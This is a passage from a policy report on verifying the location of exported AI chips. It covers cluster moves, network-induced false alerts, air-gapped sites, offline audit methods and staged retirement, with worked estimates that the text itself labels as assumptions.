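- The sale of a business. The buyer may want the hardware in its own buildings.
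- New work for older chips. Chips that a company no longer uses for training can answer customers' requests from another site.

In the last case the company often leaves the chips where they are and gives them different jobs, so their location records stay correct.

Newer systems are harder to move. Meta's traditional buildings have no liquid-cooling supply, so engineers had to place four cooling racks beside the two racks that hold the 72 GPUs. An operator moving such a system needs a site with enough space, cooling and power.

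### A move from Madrid to Zaragoza

Suppose a small GPU cloud in Madrid has 1,024 H100s in 128 servers, and its lease is about to end. It moves everything at once to a hall in Zaragoza, about 270 km away. The times below are assumptions, and they presume the Zaragoza hall is ready.

| Step | Days | Chips powered? | Is the Madrid record true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain: stop new jobs and let current ones finish | −3 to 0 | Yes | Yes |
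| Shut down, label and disconnect the cables | 0 to 2 | No | Yes |
| Pack and load | 2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Drive to Zaragoza and unload | 4 to 5 | No | No |
| Install racks, power, cooling and cables | 5 to 12 | No | No |
| Test the servers and connect them to the network | 12 to 14 | Yes, but not reporting | No |
| Confirm enrollment and correct the site | 14 | Yes | Replaced by Zaragoza |

The chips answer no pings for 14 days. With a seven-day grace period, 1,024 alerts open on day 7 and close on day 14. The record becomes false on day 4, when the trucks leave Madrid, three days before the first alert. An inspector who visited on day 3 would find every chip there, although none could answer a ping.

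If the operator forgets to correct the site on day 14, the result depends on the checking method. A move leaves the reporting agent's credential and site label on the disk, unlike a reinstall, which erases both. Once the servers have a working connection, the agent can resume reporting and label every chip "Madrid". No alert goes out, and the record could stay wrong until an inspector visits.

An IP-address lookup may detect the move. If the new hall's network provider supplies new addresses, the lookup will probably return a different city and trigger an alert that the chips are in the wrong place. If the cloud company brings its own block of addresses, geolocation databases may still list those addresses in Madrid.

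A ping system needs a landmark server in the right place to tell two sites apart. A reply from Zaragoza to a server in Madrid takes at least 2.7 ms. If it takes 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of Madrid, which is consistent with either city. If a server in Zaragoza receives a reply within 1 ms, the chip must be within 100 km of Zaragoza, which rules out Madrid.

Technicians may also put the servers back in a different order. If the location record ties each serial number to a rack and slot, the cloud provider could have up to 1,024 identity mismatches even after it corrects the city. Comparing the full list of serial numbers before and after the move would resolve all of them at once.

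An operator that needs to keep serving customers might move the cluster in batches instead. Four batches of 32 servers, each offline for six days, would trigger no silent-chip alerts under a seven-day grace period. But the cluster would be split between two cities for several weeks, so a record that lists one site for the whole cluster would be wrong about some of the chips.

#### Checking the site or only the country

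IAPS distinguishes two possible uses of a location check. The broader use is to find where a chip is, for example to compare its location with a registry, and the narrower use is to establish that the chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS says that the broader use still has unresolved problems, but that the narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

The lawful move from Madrid to Zaragoza could produce 1,024 wrong-place alerts if a regulator compares every chip with an exact address. If the regulator only wants to rule out China, the move doesn't matter once the chips in Zaragoza can answer pings. The June draft of the Chip Security Act leaves room for both approaches. The check it requires concerns diversion to a destination of concern, but the draft also lets the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each chip's location.

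The narrower check makes it harder to follow up if a chip later stops reporting, because an inspector needs an address to visit and would know only that the chip was in Spain.

### Meta's five emptied data centers

Meta filled two buildings with about 24,000 H100s each in late 2023. Its next cluster needed more power than one building could supply, so the company emptied five production data centers and built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in them "in a matter of months". Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* reports that Meta did this to combine enough power and cooling. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw about 90 MW, or 18 MW per building.

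In *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, Oladimeji (2025) quotes Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering for infrastructure, on how the company carried out the deployment. The buildings were serving live workloads, and Meta had to take them down quickly without causing outages that users would notice. To move thousands of racks faster, engineers redesigned the loading docks, built robots to move the 1,000-pound racks and designed packaging that needed no crates. They also quadrupled the networking and dug trenches for fiber between the buildings.

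#### Whether the moved racks held accelerators

Neither Meta nor Song said what was in the racks. The 129,000 H100s went into the buildings after the old racks had left, so they weren't part of the move. The weight of the old racks suggests they held ordinary servers, since a current rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs weighs about 3,000 pounds. But this evidence is weak, because older GPU racks could be much lighter.

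Some of the racks could have held accelerators, because Meta had put V100 and A100 chips, two earlier Nvidia generations, into its data centers before it built the H100 clusters. *What Happened When AI Rewrote Meta's Infrastructure Playbook* (Prickett, 2025) describes the company's early "AI zones" of 4,000 GPUs each inside its data centers. The move could therefore have involved anywhere from no accelerators, if none of the five buildings had such a zone, to 20,000, if each had one. This range is inferred, and it assumes that no building had more than one zone or a large number of GPUs outside it.

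The upper figure can show what a move of this size would do to a location system. Suppose Meta moved 20,000 accelerators at a steady rate over 120 days, or about 167 a day:

| Time each chip is offline (assumed) | Silent chips at any time | Open alerts with a seven-day grace period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about 830 | 0 |
| 14 days | about 2,330 | about 1,170 |
| 30 days | about 5,000 | about 3,830 |

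Handling each rack quickly would therefore prevent more alerts than finishing the whole project early. Robots and crateless packaging help, but only if the destination building is ready when the rack arrives.

#### Moves within one campus

Meta usually builds at least five identical buildings in one place. A ping can't distinguish between neighboring buildings, because the best accuracy CSET gives for location checks is about 32 km. If Meta moved a rack to a neighboring building, an inspector with a list for each building would find it missing from the original one, while a ping system would detect only the time the rack was switched off.

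Meta's newer Prometheus cluster makes a site even harder to define because it spans several data-center buildings, weatherproof tents and neighboring rented facilities. A record that named the building or tent would need updating whenever a rack moved to another one. Naming the campus instead would avoid those updates, and a regulator would lose little information, since a rack that stays on the campus has not crossed a border.

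### How many chips might move in a year

Meta said it had never before emptied data centers this way, so its project is not a basis for estimating an annual rate. A rough range has to come from assumptions about how long chips stay in use and how long leases last.

If each chip stays in use for five years and moves once, 20% of a fleet moves each year. This is a high case, because many chips will stay at one site until their owner retires them. In a middle case, leases last five years and a quarter of tenants leave when a lease ends, so 5% of the fleet moves each year. A low case, perhaps more typical of a hyperscaler that owns its buildings, is 1% a year.

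If each chip is offline for D days and the grace period is G days, the average number of open silent-chip alerts is

chips moved per year × (D − G) ÷ 365.

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, with D at 21 days and G at seven:

| Share moved each year (assumed) | Chips moved | Average open silent-chip alerts | Chips with the wrong site after a year if nobody updates the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 40 | 1,000 |
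| 5% | 5,000 | about 190 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | about 770 | 20,000 |

Even in the high case, fewer than 1% of the chips have an open silent-chip alert at any time. Uncorrected records are a much bigger problem, because the errors remain after the servers are running again. In the middle case, 5% of the fleet is recorded at the wrong site by the end of the year. If the checks detected all those moves, false alerts would far outnumber real ones in the earlier illustration with 500 smuggled chips.

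Alerts also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. A hyperscaler may move some racks every week, while a university may move none for four years and then move all its chips within two weeks. If the university's new building is late, the chips could be offline for months.

### When a move needs a US license

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), moving the chips to Zaragoza ordinarily doesn't count as a transfer if the Madrid cloud provider keeps them and uses them for the same purpose. An earlier license may still name an approved site or set other conditions, which the provider would have to follow.

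If the cloud company moves the cluster to Lisbon instead, the move is a reexport, even though the company still owns the chips and uses them in the same way. Whether the reexport needs a license depends on the destination, where the company is headquartered and how the chips are used.

The November 2026 rule changed the list of destinations. As Morrison Foerster explain, it restored earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and much of the Middle East. Its new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also covers transfers within them. These examples show how the rules would ordinarily apply:

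| Event | Legal category | US license needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Spanish cloud moves its chips from Madrid to Lisbon | Reexport | Ordinarily no |
| A Malaysian cloud moves its chips from Kuala Lumpur to Johor for the same use | None | Ordinarily no |
| A Malaysian cloud sells its chips to another Malaysian company | In-country transfer | Yes |
| A Malaysian cloud moves its chips from Johor to Singapore | Reexport | Yes |
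| A US company moves its own chips from Johor to Singapore | Reexport | No, if it meets the reporting requirements |
| A Chinese company moves its chips from Johor to Lisbon | Reexport | Yes |

The last row depends on where the owner is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a license for these chips, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement dates from November 2023.

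The case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An owner of H200s in Singapore therefore could not use it to move an installed cluster to Shanghai.

Waiting for a license can also prolong the silence. If the Malaysian cloud's lease in Johor ends before the company has permission to move the servers to Singapore, it may have to store them in Malaysia. They would then be silent for as long as the application takes, even though the owner is obeying the law by storing them.

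According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule had a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying cargo already in transit. The clause might have covered racks that were at sea when the rule took effect on November 19.

#### The reporting duty for US companies

BIS ties the November rule's reporting duty to the exemption for US-headquartered companies, so the rule doesn't create a general register of relocated chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor.

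If Microsoft moved its own racks from Singapore to Malaysia, it would be the reexporter and would presumably have to report the move to BIS. That report would help correct location records only if it included the chips' serial numbers and new address. If Microsoft moved the racks between two of its halls in Malaysia for the same use, the move would ordinarily not count as a transfer, so this provision would not require a report.

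#### A new customer without a new location

The rule's control on remote access can require a license when the chips stay where they are. It applies when a data center gives companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so

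12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is about 95 eight-GPU servers. A company that moves half its cluster to another site but keeps the halves connected could still exceed the limit, because the rule adds together "linked" data centers that share resources and work as a unified whole.

The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the original export. Its owner or operator may need a license, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale. Data centers that already provided this much computing power before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products, are exempt.

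The new control is a considerable change from the bureau's earlier position. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the bureau's export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. A location check cannot detect a breach of the new control.

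#### Returning chips to the United States

Under the draft Chip Security Act, a cluster that moves from Ireland to Texas would no longer have to prove its location once it arrived. But if nobody closes the Irish record, the chips could remain listed as silent permanently. The owner could fix this by recording that the chips have left the system and where they went. A move from Texas to Ireland is an export, so under the draft those chips would need a location record for the first time.

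### Apparent moves caused by the network

#### Reassigned addresses and central gateways

An operator can move a block of IP addresses between regions in minutes, but the commercial databases that map those addresses to locations may take much longer to update. Suppose a cloud company moves a block from its Hong Kong site to a new site in Malaysia. An IP lookup could then place every chip behind those addresses in Hong Kong, a destination of concern, even though none has left Malaysia. This would look more like smuggling than the same error between Madrid and Zaragoza would.

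A central gateway can cause an error that lasts for years, even if the database is accurate. One change to the gateway can also affect a whole fleet. If a company with 10,000 chips in Warsaw moves its gateway from Frankfurt to London, lookups may show all of them moving to London that afternoon.

IAPS warns against relying only on methods of this kind, because they have a long record of manipulation.

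With a ping, the detour through the gateway only enlarges the area where the chip could be. It cannot make the chip appear to be in Frankfurt, because only the chip can sign the reply.

That protection works only if the landmark server times the chip's signed reply. A proxy accepts a connection on behalf of another machine and opens a second connection to it, so a server that times only how quickly the connection is accepted measures the distance to the proxy. A proxy may also block the signed exchange entirely, in which case the server receives no reply from the chip.

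#### Cable cuts and longer routes

In September 2025, cuts to several undersea cables in the Red Sea forced traffic between Asia and Europe onto longer routes. The effect on a ping depends on whether the signal has to cross the damaged part of the network.

Take a chip in Mumbai and a landmark server in Marseille. Assume that the normal cable route is 10,000 km long and that a detour around Africa doubles it. Ignoring delays in the equipment:

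| Landmark server | Round trip before the cut | Round trip after | Maximum distance before | Maximum distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 100 ms | 200 ms | 10,000 km | 20,000 km |
| Mumbai | 1 ms | 1 ms | 100 km | 100 km |

After the cut, the circle around Marseille covers nearly the whole Earth. The smaller circle before the cut already included Beijing, so the Marseille server could not have ruled out China then either. The server in Mumbai is unaffected. A cable cut therefore does the most harm where landmark servers are far apart, or where a company sends even local traffic through a distant gateway.

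Software that estimates distance from delay could convert the extra 100 ms into thousands of kilometers of apparent movement. A cut can also cause an IP lookup to return the wrong location if the operator switches to a backup gateway abroad.

IAPS describes another way to look for moves, which is to record a chip's usual reply time and investigate if it suddenly grows or shrinks. The report acknowledges that changes in a data center's connections or in the wider internet could have the same effect. A shorter time is more informative than a longer one. Suppose a chip's recorded site is 150 km from the server and its usual reply takes 4 ms:

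- If the time rises to 12 ms, the chip is within 1,200 km. It may have moved, or its signal may be taking a longer route.
- If the time falls to 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km. A new cable could explain the change, and the recorded site is still possible.
- If the time falls to 1 ms, the chip is within 100 km. It cannot be at the recorded site, so either it has moved or the record is wrong.

An investigator can also compare a cluster's reply times with those of nearby clusters. A cable cut should slow replies from many chips across several operators at about the same time, while removing one cluster affects only that cluster. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a smuggler could move chips during a cut and blame the slow replies on the cable. But after normal service returns, the moved chips should still reply slowly or not at all.

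| Cause | IP-address lookup | Timed ping | Reporting agent with a typed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address block reassigned | Returns the old city until the database changes | Usually unaffected | Usually unaffected, unless a firewall blocks the new addresses |
| Central gateway | Returns the gateway's city | Gives a wider circle | Usually unaffected |
| Proxy | Returns the proxy's city | Can be silent, or misleading if the server times the wrong reply | Silent if the proxy blocks it |
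| Cable cut | Wrong only if traffic switches to a gateway elsewhere | Gives a wider circle on affected routes | May be silent until a connection returns |

On-site inspections avoid all of these errors.

A failed location check would be more serious if it automatically limited the chip. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify, or reduce its capabilities until the owner explains. A damaged cable could then stop lawful data centers from working. The June draft doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, so a failed check would more likely lead to an inquiry than a shutdown.

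## Clusters with no outside network connection

Some owners deliberately build clusters with no route to the outside world, so the chips in them never report. These chips may run in the same racks for years without a landmark server ever receiving a reply, whereas a damaged cable or a blocked proxy can stop a chip from reporting for a few days.

### Air gaps, firewalls and relays

People may call any of these clusters "offline", but a location system can learn different things from each:

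- An air-gapped cluster has no wired or wireless link to any outside network. Its servers can still have a fast network among themselves. Staff carry software and data in, and results out, on drives or discs.
- A firewalled cluster has a physical connection to the outside, but a firewall rejects outgoing traffic. An administrator can allow one destination by adding a rule.
- A relayed cluster lets its chips reach only one internal machine, the relay, which forwards approved messages.

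A timed ping needs a live two-way exchange, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as running over an encrypted internet connection. An air-gapped chip can't make this exchange, but a firewalled chip can once an administrator adds a rule allowing it. Nvidia's reporting agent also needs an outside address to send to, and Nvidia tells operators behind a firewall to check their proxy settings.

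If a cluster's messages pass through a relay, the relay's delay limits how precisely timing can locate a chip. If the relay forwards each message at once but adds 3 ms to the round trip, the radius of the circle around the landmark server grows by 300 km. If it saves messages and sends them once an hour, the timing can't locate the chip, because an hour's delay gives a radius of 360 million km, but the signature still shows which chip replied.

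Some secure sites use a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. An outward diode lets reports leave, but a landmark server can't send its random number in. Without that number, a regulator can't easily tell a new report from one recorded earlier.

| Cluster | Timed ping | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalled | Works if the operator allows the traffic | Works if the operator allows the traffic |
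| Relay that forwards at once | Works, with a wider circle | Works |
| Relay that stores messages | Identifies the chip but not its distance | Reports arrive late |
| Outward data diode | Doesn't work | Needs special software on both sides |
| Air-gapped | Doesn't work | Can only write files on the host |

### Who isolates clusters, and why

Classified work is the clearest reason for an air gap. US national laboratories run classified supercomputers, but the draft Chip Security Act wouldn't cover those. It would cover only chips abroad, such as those exported to allies for similar work. In 2024, France's defense ministry ordered a classified AI supercomputer from the US company HPE and the French company Orange. The ministry planned to keep it off the internet and to let only French citizens with security clearance maintain it.

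Cloud companies also sell disconnected systems. Google offers an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, which runs on hardware at the customer's site. NATO's communications agency and the German armed forces' IT company both chose it in 2025.

Other owners have weaker reasons to cut every connection:

- AI companies want to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. But a company that sells access to a model needs some connection to its customers, so it is more likely to restrict outgoing traffic than to use an air gap.
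- Banks may have to separate their systems from the internet. South Korea introduced such a rule for financial companies after a cyberattack in 2013 and began to relax it in 2024 so that they could use generative AI.
- Hospitals and medical researchers must control access to patient records. They can often do that with a firewall.
- Data-localization laws require companies to keep certain data in a country. A message containing only a chip's serial number and a signature may not break such a law, but the operator's lawyers may want a ruling first. The June draft, which Huizenga offered, tells the Commerce Department to explain how its rules would work in countries with these laws and to be flexible where necessary.
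- Universities often give their computing servers no direct route to the internet. Researchers log in through a separate machine, which could also serve as a relay.

In most of these cases the operator could let a ping through if a regulator required it. Classified sites usually can't.

### How many exported chips are affected

The number of exported accelerators in air-gapped clusters is unknown. Defense ministries have good reason to keep their figures secret, and contracts for disconnected clouds may omit the number of chips. Surveys would also be a poor guide, because a bank with one isolated server and a ministry with 5,000 isolated chips would each count as one respondent.

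Nvidia's monitoring figures don't show how many GPUs are air-gapped. Its Fleet Intelligence service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News points out that the company didn't give the total number installed. Even if it had, a GPU outside the service could be air-gapped, or its owner might not have installed the software.

Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a version of its integrity-check service that runs on the customer's premises and is meant partly for air-gapped systems. Nvidia probably offers it because some customers want it, but a product description can't show what share of the market they make up.

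Commercial clouds buy most exported chips and rent them out over a network, so those chips can't be fully air-gapped. This suggests that only a small share of all exported chips is air-gapped, perhaps between 0.5% and 5%, though this rough range is an assumption. The share behind strict firewalls could be many times higher, but operators could bring most of those chips into a ping system by changing a setting.

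The table uses the earlier example, in which smugglers have diverted 500 of 100,000 chips. It assumes that all the isolated chips trigger an alert and that no other lawful chip does.

| Share of lawful chips that are air-gapped (assumed) | Permanent false alerts | Real alerts as share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 500 | 50% |
| 2% | about 2,000 | 20% |
| 5% | about 5,000 | 9% |

Operators also vary widely around the average. A hyperscaler might have a few isolated halls in a very large fleet, while a defense laboratory might have no connected accelerators.

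### Why waiting and retrying don't help

Most lawful gaps in a chip's reporting end, but an air-gapped chip stays offline indefinitely. With a seven-day grace period, its alert opens on day 7 and stays open for the remaining 358 days of the year. That is as much alert time as about 16 absences of 30 days each would produce. A 90-day grace period would only delay the alert until day 90.

Sending more pings to an air-gapped chip doesn't help, because every attempt fails. Repeated pings do help when congestion blocks them at random. If it blocks 10% of pings, three attempts reduce the chance of hearing nothing to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

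An air-gapped chip's failure to reply also gives no information about its location, because the chip would not reply whether it was in its approved hall or had been moved to Shenzhen. When a connected chip stops replying, that is at least unusual, so an investigator has some reason to look into it.

The draft's allowance for repair time doesn't help these sites, because an air gap isn't a fault to be repaired. But the owner knows about the air gap before the chips arrive, so a regulator could agree on another check as a condition of the export, rather than discover the problem from thousands of alerts.

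### Checks that work without a connection

#### On-site audits

An inspector can read a chip's serial number without a network connection. Avellar describes an inspection in which the operator first sends the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and records of the chips' arrival. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list, take photographs stamped with time and place, copy the inventory records and write a report. A defense laboratory might refuse several of these requests, including those for the map and the photographs.

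Serial numbers alone aren't enough to show that the original servers are still in place. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

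Avellar therefore recommends checking the people hosting inspectors against names submitted in advance, testing that equipment works and looking for tampered labels. Having a running chip sign a random number would be a stronger check. An inspector could do this in an air-gapped cluster by bringing the number and a list of the chips' public keys, then watching a technician run the test. A replica couldn't produce the signature unless someone had secretly connected it to the real chip.

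The draft law lists "periodic" audits as one of several acceptable mechanisms but sets no interval for them. BIS already requires a report every six months from Data Center Validated End Users, operators it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. If inspectors visited that often, a chip that disappeared just after a visit would go unnoticed for almost six months, and the average delay would be three months. An operator that knew the date could also borrow the chips back for the visit. Rehman notes that nuclear inspections are random or at very short notice, and doing the same for chips would make such borrowing harder.

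The cost per visit is uncertain. If a visit by two inspectors costs $20,000, including travel and the report, two visits a year would cost about $39 per chip at a site with 1,024 chips, but $1,250 per chip at a site with 32. Visiting 200 sites twice a year would cost $8 million. Avellar puts the yearly cost of a whole network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million, so checking a fairly small number of isolated sites could cost as much as checking all the connected ones.

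Avellar suggests having accredited private auditors do the inspections because BIS has too few staff, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Monitoring the doors could cover the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that all chips entering or leaving a data center pass through portals that both sides monitor. It estimates that setup would take less than two years and cites inspection arrangements from START, the US–Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons. The method suits a large facility with few entrances better than a university machine room.

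#### Written attestations

A signed statement doesn't need a network connection, and providing one every six months would probably require little beyond the staff time for a stock count. However, the statement doesn't prove where the chips are.

Many isolated sites may also fail the draft's condition that the US company keep continuous control of its chips. A US cloud company that sells a disconnected system to a foreign ministry loses that control if the ministry's staff run it. The French arrangement reserves maintenance for cleared French citizens, which would make it very hard for a US company to supervise repairs directly. The Secretary of Commerce could accept a foreign body as reliable, but would then depend on that government's word about its own chips.

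#### A landmark server inside the facility

A regulator could install a trusted server inside the air-gapped cluster. The server would ping the chips every day over the internal network and save their signed replies, and an inspector would collect the log at the next visit. The log would show whether each chip had replied throughout the six months between visits, which an inspection alone can't show.

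If a chip takes 1 ms to sign its reply, the distance measurement can establish only that the chip is within 100 km of the server, even if it is in the next rack. An inspector would therefore have to check that no private cable runs out of the building to chips somewhere else.

The bigger problem is that the regulator would no longer control the place where the server sits. Somebody could move the server and the chips on the same truck, and the chips would still answer it as quickly as before. A fixed mount, tamper-evident seals and a battery-powered clock that records power cuts would make this harder. Satellite positioning would need an antenna, which the site might forbid, and smugglers can fake the signal. Avellar also warns that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements directly, and this server would spend months in a building run by the operator being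 checked.

There is no good basis for estimating what a landmark server at an isolated site would cost. Ordinary landmark servers are cheap partly because each can serve many data centers and a regulator can rent them from cloud companies. An isolated site would need its own server and an inspector to look after it.

#### Signed files carried out by hand

The reporting agent's offline mode already writes its data to files, but Nvidia doesn't describe them as signed, so an operator could edit a serial number before handing them over. A stronger version would work like a very slow ping:

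1. The regulator sends the operator a fresh random number.
2. Staff carry the number into the cluster on approved media.
3. Each chip signs the number, together with the fingerprints of its firmware.
4. Security staff inspect the file and carry it out.
5. The regulator checks every signature against the keys on record.

Existing integrity checks use such a number. Intel documents a program that generates one before requesting an integrity check of an Nvidia GPU. However, Fleet Intelligence runs its daily check only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, so operators of older chips would need other software.

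The signatures would show that the chips exist, work and are still accessible to the operator, but not where they are. If the exchange takes two days, a smuggler has time to send the number abroad and get the signatures back. The check would be better at catching an operator that had sold its chips than one that had moved them abroad for its own use, because the seller would need the buyer to keep cooperating to pass the check.

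The main burden is staff time, especially for the security review of each file. A monthly file might be practical for a bank but not for a laboratory that needs several officials to approve every disc that leaves the building.

#### Returned chips, cameras and satellites

Avellar also proposes random return requests. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a US embassy or similar office. If BIS asked a site for five chips at random, it would have a 97% chance of picking at least one missing chip if half of the site's chips were missing, and a 41% chance if a tenth were.

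Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt most operators. Avellar cites an observed replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or about five chips, among 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. That rate is far below the 4% used in the repair examples, which may therefore be too pessimistic for well-run clusters. But a classified site might never let a chip that had processed secrets leave the building, and CSET's researchers judged that mail-in inspections aren't secure enough.

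Live video avoids the travel but requires an outgoing connection. Satellite images can be taken without the operator's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two large data centers with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. Images can show that a large site was never finished, but they can't show which chips are inside or reveal a few racks in an ordinary office building.

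| Check | Interval | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Six months (assumed) | $20,000 a visit (assumed) | Where the chips were between visits |
| Written attestation | Six months (assumed) | Staff time for a stock count | Whether the statement is true |
| Internal landmark server | Daily pings, with the log collected at each audit | A server for each site, plus the audit | Whether the server and chips moved together |
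| Hand-carried signed files | One month (assumed) | Staff time and security review | Where the chips were when they signed |
| Random return | On request | Shipping, a spare chip and checks by embassy staff | Whether the chips that nobody requested are there |

Combining an audit with an internal landmark server is the most intrusive option, but it also gives the most complete coverage, because the audit establishes where the server is and the server's log covers the months between visits.

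### Whether isolated sites should be exempt

The security case against any outward channel is strongest for classified sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that attackers who found a flaw in a location mechanism might use it to locate or disrupt sensitive government and military chips. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the access mechanism the following year.

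Part of the center's argument is out of date because it addressed the bill as introduced, which would have made officials study ways to disable diverted chips. The June draft doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. A working ping could still reveal a secret site, because it necessarily shows roughly where the chip is.

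The danger to model weights depends on how much data the channel can carry. Suppose a relay allows each of 1,024 chips to send 1 kilobyte a day, or about 1 megabyte in total. Copying a 1-terabyte model through it would take about 2,700 years. But an encryption key fits easily into one message, and a flaw in the relay's software might let an attacker send instructions into the cluster. It would be reasonable for a company guarding weights to accept those risks and for a military laboratory to refuse them.

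Inspectors can also pose a security risk. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that someone with access to a shared data center can plant a spying device or alter hardware. Their concern was Chinese companies that rent space beside American ones, but a French or Indian defense official might have the same worry about an American inspector.

The enforcement objection to exempting isolated clusters from all checks is that anyone can disconnect a cluster from the network. If declaring a site isolated were enough, a smuggler could buy 2,000 chips in Malaysia, describe the site as air-gapped and send the chips to China the next week. The exemption would also cover the military and intelligence sites where a forbidden use would be hardest to detect. Supporters of the bill don't ask for such an exemption. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents on-site audits as the option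 that protects air-gapped data centers.

The Secretary can waive the draft's requirements only after finding that they place an undue burden on US competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave no adequate remedy under existing law against competition from foreign chips. A single secret laboratory would be very unlikely to meet all three conditions.

Nvidia's planned rule for foreign GPU clouds raises the same question sooner. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a supplier with a base in Malaysia, as saying he would gladly promise to use the Fleet Intelligence software if it helped customers get approval. A supplier building an air-gapped cluster can't make that promise. Nvidia also plans to keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery. Those checks could take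 the place of the software, but Nvidia hasn't said what happens to operators that don't use it.

It is reasonable to exempt a site from pings if it can show why it has no connection, but exempting it from physical checks is much harder to justify, at least for a private company. For an ally's classified site, the practical compromise may be an audit by that country's own cleared inspectors, using random numbers that BIS supplies. BIS would still have to trust the inspectors, but it could check the chips' signatures itself.

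## Staged retirement, resale and disposal

Owners eventually retire every chip, and a retired chip permanently stops reporting. If nobody closes its location record, the silent-chip alert stays open indefinitely, as it does for an air-gapped chip. The chip may be in a storeroom, in another company's server or in pieces at a recycling plant.

### How a cluster shuts down

Suppose a GPU cloud in Dublin has a cluster of 2,048 A100s in 256 servers and retires it over several months to free up power for newer chips. The times and quantities are assumptions.

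| Week | What happens | Chips reporting | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cloud stops accepting new customers for the cluster | 2,048 | The cloud |
| 4 | Staff unenroll half the servers and switch them off | 1,024 | The cloud |
| 8 | 16 servers return to service for a customer whose job is late | 1,152 | The cloud |
| 12 | Staff unenroll the remaining servers and switch them off | 0 | The cloud |
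| 14 | Technicians move everything to a storeroom and keep 96 GPUs as spares | 0 | The cloud |
| 16 | A broker buys 1,600 chips and a recycler buys 352 | 0 | The broker, the recycler and the cloud |
| 20 | 80 of the broker's chips come online at a company in Milan | 80 | The Milan company owns those 80 |

Reports stop long before ownership changes. With a seven-day grace period, 1,024 alerts open in week 5, when the chips are still in their racks and have no buyer.

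An investigator who saw only the reports would see half a site disappear, a few servers return, everything disappear again, and then 80 chips turn up under a new owner in another country. A smuggler selling a cluster piece by piece could produce the same reports. But the Dublin company can account for the 1,968 chips still not reporting in week 20. The broker or its customers have 1,520, the recycler took 352, and 96 are in boxes.

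Nvidia's command for unenrolling a host deletes the host's credentials and the service's network addresses, so the agent can no longer send reports. Nvidia recommends the command for decommissioning a machine, but also for switching to another service and for fixing login problems. The command has no field for a reason, so an outside observer can't tell from the unenrollment alone which of the three applies.

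The documented steps don't delete the site label either. If the Dublin company sold a server to a buyer in Milan without erasing its disk, and the buyer re-enrolled it without entering a new label, the server would still report its location as Dublin. Using a ping to locate the server would avoid this error.

Some clusters shut down all at once instead of gradually. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom* reports that only about 0.5% of its servers were idle in the month it was retired, November 2024. A location system would have lost track of nearly all the GPUs at the same time.

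A data center can retire its storage before or after its chips. *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2024) describes the disposal of Summit's storage while the computer was still in use. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Gonsiorowski told users on October 14 (*LC User Meeting*, 2025) that Sierra and two other machines had retired, but that their file systems would stay up until November 3. Network traffic from a site is therefore poor evidence that its accelerators are still there.

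#### From the rack to the shredder

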